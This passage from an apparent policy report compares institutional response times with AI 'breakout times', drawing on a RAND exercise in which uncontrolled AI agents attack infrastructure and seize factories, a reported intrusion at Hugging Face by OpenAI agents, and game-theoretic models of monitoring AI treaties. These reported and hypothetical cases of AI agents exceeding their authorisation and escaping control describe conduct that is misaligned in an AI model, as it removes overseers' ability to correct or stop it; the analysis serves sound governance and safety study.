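The executive's best case also assumes that the disaster leaves people able to respond. Chernobyl could prompt a treaty because governments everywhere still functioned after it, despite the terrible damage. A serious but reversible AI failure could do the same. But if the first serious failure had a negative breakout time, it would already be irreversible when people detected it, so the warning would come too late for them to reverse it.

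Russell makes a related comparison for the period before any failure. He suggests that an important threshold comes when the time left until AI systems escape human control is shorter than the time needed to work out how to control them. Most people he talks to think the world has already passed it, but no one has measured either length of time.

### A simulated crisis

A government facing a spreading AI failure would act without waiting for a treaty. RAND tested how senior officials might respond in the first days, using a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50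 places across the four runs, including 11 in the last run, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

In the first part of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals were unknown, were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

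The biggest obstacle in all four runs was not knowing who had attacked. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so although they knew from the start that the attack was real, they could not choose a response until they knew who was behind it. Verification was therefore a bigger task for them than for the cloud company in the invented example, which only had to work out what its odd traffic was.

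The players also lacked options. They wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do this selectively. They had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. The players also asked how much harm the emergency measures would do, which nobody had worked out beforehand. These questions about execution delayed the decision, because a committee can hardly order a shutdown without knowing whether one is possible.

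In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and data network that officials would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed how the public would react. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and prepare to disable dangerous robots. A government could begin these on the first day, while investigators were still looking for the attacker. This would shorten R even if the investigation took just as long.

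A real committee might also have to debate whether it was facing an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers set out in advance how to escalate an alarm and practise doing it. RAND's players did not need a threshold because 26 people had died, but a less obvious failure might not reach such a committee for weeks.

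The exercise is good evidence of what officials would lack, but it does not measure R, because RAND's designers set the one-week gap between the two parts and nobody had to carry out a decision. The game also started late in the failure, and by the second part many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

A week to identify the attacker is still a believable assumption. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI owned the agents and had their records, but it didn't connect them to the break-in until nine days afterward. A government starting from the victims' side would have had less evidence, although its intelligence agencies would also have been looking. For agents that intrude and spread, where T could be minutes to weeks, the breakout time might run out before the committee had identified the attacker.

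All four groups said that working with China would be vital against a rogue AI and that a private line to Beijing, set up in advance, would help.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create something similar, which the White House announced on 25 September as "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. At a summit in Beijing in May, they had decided to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held a first round shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

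China confirmed the agreement the next day. The two governments' statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, differ mainly in the name of the technology, which the American statement calls "super intelligence". InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that neither government gave a starting date or explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would share.

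In a November speech, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were still creating their direct channel for communicating about AI. He described it as a way for each country to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

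By late November, neither government had announced that the channel was open. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Two months is not unusually slow for such a project. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working ten weeks later. The hotline only had to connect two governments that already knew what their own forces were doing, while an AI channel also needs private companies to supply information.

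In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, the US and China would each first need rules that make their large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

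Specialists expect different thresholds for using the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face crossed from one country to the other, it would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. The lower threshold would give earlier warning but would also require companies and governments to reveal more to a rival, which could make them reluctant to use the channel.

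It is also unclear who would answer a message, a question the investor Stephen Wu raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If the message reached a technical office, someone there would still have to alert the people who could order a response, and that time would count towards R.

The channel could help most with verification. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A message admitting that a company had lost control of its agents could answer the question that held up RAND's players. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Regular contact beforehand might make an honest message easier to believe, especially if it were backed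 by technical evidence that the other side could check.

A government also can't pass on what its companies have not yet noticed or reported to it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself did not know for at least half of the twelve weeks before Australia heard, so a hotline could have shortened only the rest of the delay.

### Response times beside breakout times

This table compares these response times with four possible breakout times. "Yes" means the institution would have finished responding before the point of no return.

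| Response | R | B = 1 hour | B = 1 week | B = 3 months | B = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks its own evaluation, from the alert of 19 July 2026 | about a day | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Regulators ground the 737 MAX, from the second crash | 1 to 3 days | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Developers report an incident under the EU, California or New York rules | 1 to 15 days, for the notice alone | no | depends on the rule | yes | yes |
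| US national security committee faces rogue AI agents | unmeasured; a week to identify the attacker in RAND's scenario | no | no, if the response has to wait for that | unknown | unknown |
| US regulator approves trading pauses, from the flash crash | 5 weeks | no | no | yes | yes |
| UK passes its Coronavirus Act, from the WHO's alarm | 8 weeks | no | no | yes | yes |
| US and China open an incident channel, from the agreement | more than 2 months, not finished | no | no | unknown | unknown |
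| Early notification convention enters into force, from Chernobyl | 6 months | no | no | no | yes |
| EU postpones its high-risk duties, from the proposal | 8 months | no | no | no | yes |
| SB 53 takes effect, from its introduction | 12 months | no | no | no | yes |
| EU AI Act enters into force, from the proposal | 3 years 3 months | no | no | no | no |
| Montreal Protocol enters into force, from the ozone hole paper | 3 years 7 months | no | no | no | no |
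| Governments adopt the WHO Pandemic Agreement, from the Covid-19 emergency | more than 5 years | no | no | no | no |
| Nonproliferation Treaty enters into force, from the UN resolution | 8 years | no | no | no | no |

No institution in the table could act within an hour. Only automatic measures, like the five-second trading pause in the flash crash, are fast enough. Within a week, a company can stop its own systems and a regulator can use an existing power. Three months is enough for a narrow new rule or an emergency law if people take the alarm seriously from the start. A new treaty takes longer than that, and the only one in the table that fits within two years does little more than require states to report accidents.

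Many of these figures make institutions look faster than they are. Verification was quick when an aircraft crashed or a reactor exploded because everyone could see what had happened. The law-making times for SB 53 and the AI Act start when somebody proposed a text, so they leave out the time it took to decide that a law was necessary. Almost all the responses in the table were also eventually completed. But the slow cases were not emergencies, and a government that believed it had three months might move much faster than the EU did between 2021 and 2024.

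Response times also add up when one institution has to wait for another. Suppose a failure has a breakout time of one week. A developer takes 5 days to report it, which the EU code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach, and a regulator then needs 3 days to act, as the FAA did. Each step alone would fit within the week, but together they take 8 days. If the developer reported within 24 hours, the regulator would finish by day 4.

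## Breakout between states that agree to limit AI

When states agree to limit AI, each has to worry that another will secretly break the agreement. Treaty breakout time runs from the start of a violation to a decisive capability, an advantage that the other side can no longer match or undo. Like the nuclear measure, it begins at onset, so it corresponds to T, not B. If a violator needs 12 months and its rival takes 5 to find out, the rival has 7 months left to restart its own programme or stop the violator's.

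### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The negotiators of the Iran deal could start from the amount of uranium needed for one bomb, but AI has no agreed equivalent. The nearest substitute is training compute, measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations chips perform while training a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with FLOP limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They also point out that the same amount of compute produces better models every year as developers improve their algorithms and data, so the dangerous amount falls over time, unlike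 the uranium needed for a bomb.

Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they have trouble seeing progress in software, because a better training method may be a few pages of code. MIRI's draft treaty bans research that leads towards superintelligence and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. A state can also steal a finished model by copying its weights, which gives it the full result of someone else's training run. A state that steals a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium.

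AI that can do research could make breakout short even for a state with few chips. Two countries that paused at a high level of AI capability would each have a head start like that of a state with 20 percent enriched uranium, because the models they were allowed to keep could do the research for a breakout. In Gan's equation, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. A covert project with only 1 percent of the compute, but with the systems from the end of the takeoff that speed up research tenfold, would therefore advance as fast as the full programme did at the start (10 × √0.01 = 1). If the pace rose in direct proportion to compute, the project would be ten times slower. Nobody has measured which relationship is closer to the truth for AI that does its own research.

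It is also unclear what an AI breakout would achieve, whereas the military value of a first nuclear weapon is fairly well understood. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that human-level AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country with far better AI would still have to fear its rival's missiles, and a breakout might take much longer to become decisive, if it ever did.

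The comparison works best for chips. Like centrifuges, AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Most proposals for an AI treaty therefore start by counting chips.

### Why a pause becomes less stable as compute grows

Counting chips does not stop their number from growing, and Gan studies how that growth affects an agreement. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months. Both continue their safety research and keep adding chips, so their compute still doubles every six months.

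A follower that cheats can advance by doing its own research or by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but slows as there is less left to copy. A follower that cheats on the first day therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

If the follower waits before cheating, it has more chips with which to close the same gap. Its own research runs twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year, to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, so a government that watched only that gap would think it was as safe as on the first day.

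The catch-up time is Gan's version of treaty breakout time. He subtracts the time the leader needs to restart its own programme and calls the result the response window:

response window = catch-up time − time to restart

D must be shorter than this window for the leader to discover the violation in time. Because the window shrinks during the pause, a fixed standard for inspectors goes out of date. Inspectors who can find any violation within ten months are fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later they would be more than a month too late.

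### Deterrence and participation

Gan then works out when both countries would prefer to comply. He gives each outcome a value, using the same arbitrary scale for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. If monitoring reveals cheating, the other country will restart its own programme, because racing is worth more to it than waiting (1.0 against 0.6). A cheater that is caught in time therefore ends up in a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

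Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a continuing violation, and *w* the response window in months. If exposure is equally likely at any moment, a violation escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

The left side is the average result of cheating. Solving for *m* gives the deterrence condition:

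*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*

Here 2.2 is how much better a successful breakout is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better a joint pause is than a race. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at an assumed cost of 27*m*. It will sign only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race after this expense, so 2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0. This is the participation condition:

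*m* ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. In the main example, the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
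|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would reject the arrangement in the last row even though it would deter cheating.

Deterrence in this sense leaves a good deal of risk. At the start of the pause, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to expose a violation is enough to deter a follower under the assumed values, even though a follower that cheated would have a 68 percent chance of catching up undetected. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. Each country would lose 5.2 from that much monitoring and gain only 1.5 from the pause.

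Meeting both conditions makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a country that expects its rival to race still does best by racing too. Gan also solves each review of the agreement separately, so his model does not capture what governments might do if they expected the agreement to end. They might start preparing to race well before month 18.9.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs mostly one at a time.

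| Change to the main example | Last month in which both conditions hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the model's range) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, and its own research the rest | 2.5 |
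| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, so a response window of 3.45 months is enough.

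A slow restart does more damage than its length suggests, because each month it takes shortens the window by a month at every date. If restarting took longer than about five months, the window would be too short on the first day. Gan's leader also needs no time to verify a finding or decide what to do, because every finding is true and public. Real governments would have to argue about the evidence first, and that delay would make the window too short sooner, just as a slow restart would.

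Breakout time is shorter between more equal rivals because the follower depends less on copying. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, even this agreement could start. Between two countries with the same capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive.

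### How much weight the dates can bear

The payoffs and the calibration are illustrative. Gan writes that the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

When the agreement holds depends heavily on the assumed danger. The values above imply a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the scenario on which Gan bases his takeoff implies about 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower could predict this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race safe enough for the leader's threat to restart to be believable. The agreement then holds until month 10.4. If Gan instead lowers the risk of an unrestrained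 takeoff from 75 to 25 percent, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails at month 0.1.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which does not follow from Gan's own simulation. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen systems but then slows down because it has nobody to copy from. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The short catch-up time matters only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead, for example by attacking its rival or making a demand the rival can't refuse.

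The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates. In every variation with a positive window, the window was shorter after two years than at the start. This follows from assuming that compute keeps growing during the pause and that more compute makes secret research faster, both of which are easy to accept.

### Limiting and rolling back compute

MIRI's draft agreement tries to lengthen breakout time by keeping every country far from the dangerous level. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The limit is below the compute used to train 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would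 be far worse than setting it too low.

A violator could exceed the limit quickly. If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. One such run would not give a country a decisive capability. The country would have to keep training for much longer or use many more chips, and the treaty breakout time is how long that would take. The limit therefore gives other countries time to respond only if they know where nearly all the chips are.

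Under MIRI's draft agreement, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Those chips would be moved to monitored facilities, and every new chip would be tracked from the factory. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but other countries would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

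Past smuggling suggests that finding the chips would be hard. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total compute. Inspectors inside China would find more than outsiders working from court records and press reports, since a large data centre is hard to hide from someone who can visit it. But inspectors would miss many of these chips if they relied on sales records alone.

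States could also go beyond a freeze and reduce the compute they already have. Some readers of Plan A, the proposal covered next, asked why the two countries should not destroy a large share of their chips. Gan's equation for the follower gives a rough estimate of the effect. If compute stopped growing on the first day of the pause, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months, so the agreement would no longer have an expiry date. Also destroying half the follower's compute would lengthen the catch-up time to about 18 months, and destroying 90 percent would lengthen it to about 24.

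Those gains are small because, in the equation, copying needs no compute. In practice a follower would need chips to reproduce the leader's methods, so a rollback would probably add more time than this. Keeping the leader's methods from the follower would also help. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3.

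Deleting the most capable models would put a violator further from the dangerous level, but is much harder to verify than destroying chips, because the weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives. If one country deleted its best models and the other kept copies of its own, the cheater would be ahead from the first day.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree on joint controls in 2029. Together they raise the permitted level of AI capability, pause in 2035 when AI systems match the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the goal is to slow superintelligence until the world is ready for it,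 because the researchers don't think people can prevent it altogether.

Each country would move its chips into data centres that the other could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and other methods. The monitoring technology does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, monitoring would cost little compared with the data centres, and cheaper monitoring is the change that helps most in Gan's model.

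One Plan A author gives a median estimate of 0.5 percent of the world's compute for a competent Chinese attempt at a covert project. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in a world with 200 million, about half of which do AI research. According to the summary, a larger project using the 1.5 percent of chips that the two countries fail to trace would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

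The AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade is much longer than Gan's 12 months, mainly because the two figures have different endpoints. Gan measures the time until the follower reaches the leader's frozen level, which it does largely by copying. In compute terms, the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7 percent of the leader's. The AI Futures Project's decade ends when a covert project has gone far beyond that level with almost nobody to copy from. Both estimates could be right, because a covert project might match the permitted systems in a year and then take many more years to build anything decisive.

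The longer figure depends on algorithms not becoming much more efficient. According to *Introducing Plan A*, if a university-sized computer could train a dangerous system, countries that distrust each other could no longer make a verifiable deal, because anyone might be hiding a few such computers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related problem with keeping new methods secret between the two governments. If both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. Plan A is meant to slow this kind of progress by relying on more compute rather than better algorithms, since ideas are much harder to guard than chips.

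It also proposes publishing the code and algorithms that companies use for training. Outsiders could then check whether the systems were safe, and no company or country could easily gain a secret lead. But people running a covert project could read them too. One of its authors has estimated this trade-off for three levels of openness.

| Policy | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
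|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38 percent | 90 percent |
| Auditors see everything and pass on agreed information | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Auditors and researchers stay sealed off | 7 percent | none |

These are personal estimates, but the tradeoff is real, because publication helps inspectors and safety researchers but also speeds up a cheater. In Gan's model, doubling the rate of diffusion would cut the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to about 9.

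### If the deal breaks down

The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that trying would not be worthwhile. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a covert project could be worthwhile without winning, because China might gain simply from slowing the United States down. One of the scenario's authors gives a higher figure, about 20 percent, for a covert project overtaking the deal or getting far enough to force the others to respond.

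Another member of the team estimates about a 50 percent chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within its first ten years. An open collapse would be easier to detect than a covert project, but both countries would then race with all the chips they had added during the deal. A slowdown that ended this way could leave them worse off than no slowdown, because progress would restart at a faster pace.

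Plan A proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres there. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own as it left, so that the other could not seize them. Alternatively, each country could control a kill switch for the other's data centres. Either way, both would fall back on smaller stores of compute, sized in advance by agreement to reflect the balance of power before the deal. According to one author, placing the data centres farther from the rival would make it more likely that the two sides fought over them, or that neither bothered to destroy them.

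If the destruction worked, it would remove much of the compute growth that shortens the catch-up time in Gan's model. But a covert project would keep its chips, and researchers would keep what they had learned since 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2036, the countries might have the compute of 2029 but the algorithms of 2036, and perhaps models as good as the best human experts. Such models would speed up research, so the situation would be more dangerous than before the deal, even with the same number of chips.

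Friedman makes a political objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that Plan A wins China over by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Letting China catch up would give it a stronger reason to sign, but according to Gan's results, an agreement between equals leaves less time to respond to cheating.

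### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres with missiles. The three argue that such projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers already deter each other this way, much as nuclear powers do through mutual assured destruction.

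A state that discovers a breakout could respond faster through sabotage than by restarting its own research and trying to win a race, or by waiting years for a treaty. If it had prepared a cyberattack in advance, carrying it out might take days rather than months.

But a state without an agreement still has to notice the breakout in time, and it has no inspectors. Satellites can spot the construction of a giant new data centre, but it is much harder to tell whether a company is using its existing data centres to automate research or to serve customers. The states that most need to respond quickly would have to rely on spies to detect a breakout.

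There is also no agreed point at which a project becomes an aggressive bid for dominance. Any large training run by a leading company might qualify, and a nervous government could attack a project that posed no threat. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger before human-level AI is a long period of ambiguity in which states miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could be more stabilising, which is also an argument against long pauses. But a verified pause would reduce some of that ambiguity, because each side could see what the other was doing. Deterrence by sabotage adds to the ambiguity because it gives each side a reason to hide its projects from attack.

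A successful attack may also cause only a short delay. Engineers can restore a corrupted training run from a backup and rebuild a damaged data centre, and the algorithms would survive. The attacker would have to strike again, probably against better defences. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but the target might be a nuclear power that would retaliate. A shorter breakout time also increases the pressure to strike on weak evidence. The Arms Control Association saw this danger in short breakout estimates for Iran.

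Whether the threat is believable and how valuable a breakout would be both depend on whether superior AI would let a country disarm its rivals. If it would, the rivals might risk a war to stop that country. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, they would have much less reason to bomb a data centre, and the country building it could reasonably expect them not to.

An agreement can also allow sabotage. MIRI's draft lets the coalition disrupt work on superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure fail. Coalition members would have evidence from inspectors and a limit written in advance, so they would be less likely to attack the wrong project. They would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state that had broken the limit.

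## Whether commitments matter when there is little time

In Gan's model, the threat to restart research deters a cheater only if the leader would prefer restarting to waiting. AI companies have a similar problem when they promise to stop work on a dangerous model. The promise is easy to make, but they may lose their place in the market if they keep it. A short breakout time seems to make this worse, because nobody has time to enforce the promise.

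### Three kinds of promise

A promise to refrain rules out a dangerous act, as MIRI's draft treaty would rule out training runs above a fixed size. A promise to respond sets out what someone will do if a particular thing happens. For example, a company might promise to shut down agents that reach the internet without permission. A promise to prepare requires a company to have the means of responding, such as an off switch or a trained emergency team, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

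These promises apply at different times. A promise to refrain applies every day, and a company can break it long before any failure begins. A promise to prepare has a deadline, when an inspector can check whether the off switch exists. A promise to respond applies only after someone has detected a failure, when the breakout time has already started. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the company would keep it. A drill can show that staff know how to shut a system down, but not that their managers would let them do it in the week of a product launch.

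### The argument that promises to respond are worthless

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A promise changes what people do only if breaking it brings a penalty, either from an authority or through a damaged reputation.
2. Both kinds of penalty take longer to arrive than a short breakout time.
3. After the point of no return, no penalty can restore what people have lost.
4. So when B is short, a promise to respond makes no difference.

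A promise can also work without penalties. In the invented cloud example with a T of 15 days, the companies had 6 days to respond but took 10, including 5 spent deciding what to do. If they had agreed beforehand to shut down the affected servers as soon as they confirmed the cause, they would have needed only 3 days to confirm it and 2 to carry out the shutdown, finishing on day 14 with a day to spare. The engineers would have acted because they had standing orders, not because they feared a penalty. But this works only if no manager reopens the question. A manager about to lose a large customer might well do so, and then the sceptic is right that something has to stop her.

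Authorities punish slowly. For example, the SEC issued its order against Knight Capital more than 14 months after the trading loss. But a late penalty still deters people if they expect it. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a fine of $100 million due in two years is equivalent to about $83 million today, so the delay reduces it by only about a sixth. A company has more reason to ignore the fine if it thinks nobody will be able to prove the breach.

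Damage to a company's reputation can come sooner. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of loss of control. In mid-September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the company had not published them and might have broken California law, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had announced less than two weeks earlier that its model Astra was nearly ready for release. Anyone can notice a missing document, but outsiders might never find out if engineers took five hours to stop a dangerous run after promising to stop it within one.

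The sceptic's argument about the point of no return depends on what has become irreversible. The SEC could still punish Knight even though the firm could not get its money back. If people had permanently lost control of the world to AI systems, nobody could collect a fine. But the threat of a fine would hardly matter in that case, because a manager who believed the alarm would already have every reason to stop the system. If she hesitated, it would more likely be because she thought the alarm was false.

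The argument also doesn't apply to promises to refrain or prepare, because a company can break those before anything has gone wrong. A regulator could fine a company for having no off switch even if it had no incidents that year. So the sceptic has a good case only against promises to respond that depend on a fresh decision by somebody who would rather not keep them.

### The argument that only promises can work

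The opposing argument also assumes a short breakout time. If B is one hour, people have no time to meet about whether to shut down a profitable system, so they must decide beforehand.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies this reasoning to governments. It argues that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might let a company reach human-level AI within a few months of training. Governments would therefore need the rules in place beforehand. The response times of past treaties support this, since none could have taken effect within three months of an alarm.

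The two arguments are compatible. The sceptic doubts that people will want to keep a promise when the time comes, and the opponent points out that they will have no time to make a new plan. If both are right, people need to decide in advance and make the decision hard to reverse. Strategists and economists were studying how to do that long before anyone applied it to AI.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. A promise never to retreat would be much less convincing. By this standard, a company that publishes a pledge to pause has only announced an intention, because it can still choose to continue training. To commit itself in Schelling's sense, it would have to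 give somebody else the power to stop its training runs, or sign contracts that made breaking the pledge very expensive.

Schelling was mostly interested in commitments that influence an opponent who sees them and changes course. A company's threat has no such effect on a chain reaction among trading programs. A commitment can help against an accident only by making the response faster or more certain. It can still influence people, such as those at rival companies deciding whether to make the same pledge.

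Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why even well-meaning people break such promises. In one of its examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build. The original plan stops being the best one once the houses are there, even though the government has learned nothing new and is no less honest. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a fixed rule can produce better results than letting policymakers choose the best action each time.

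A pledge to pause AI training if a model reaches a dangerous level can fail in the same way. Making the pledge may reassure regulators, attract cautious employees and encourage rivals to follow. By the time a model reaches that level, the company has had most of these benefits, and pausing will mainly harm it. Rivals who foresee this will put little trust in the pledge.

### When automatic triggers help

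An automatic trigger avoids the problem because no one has to decide anything when the alarm comes. The exchange's five-second pause in the flash crash worked this way. But a trigger also acts on false alarms, which people might have recognised.

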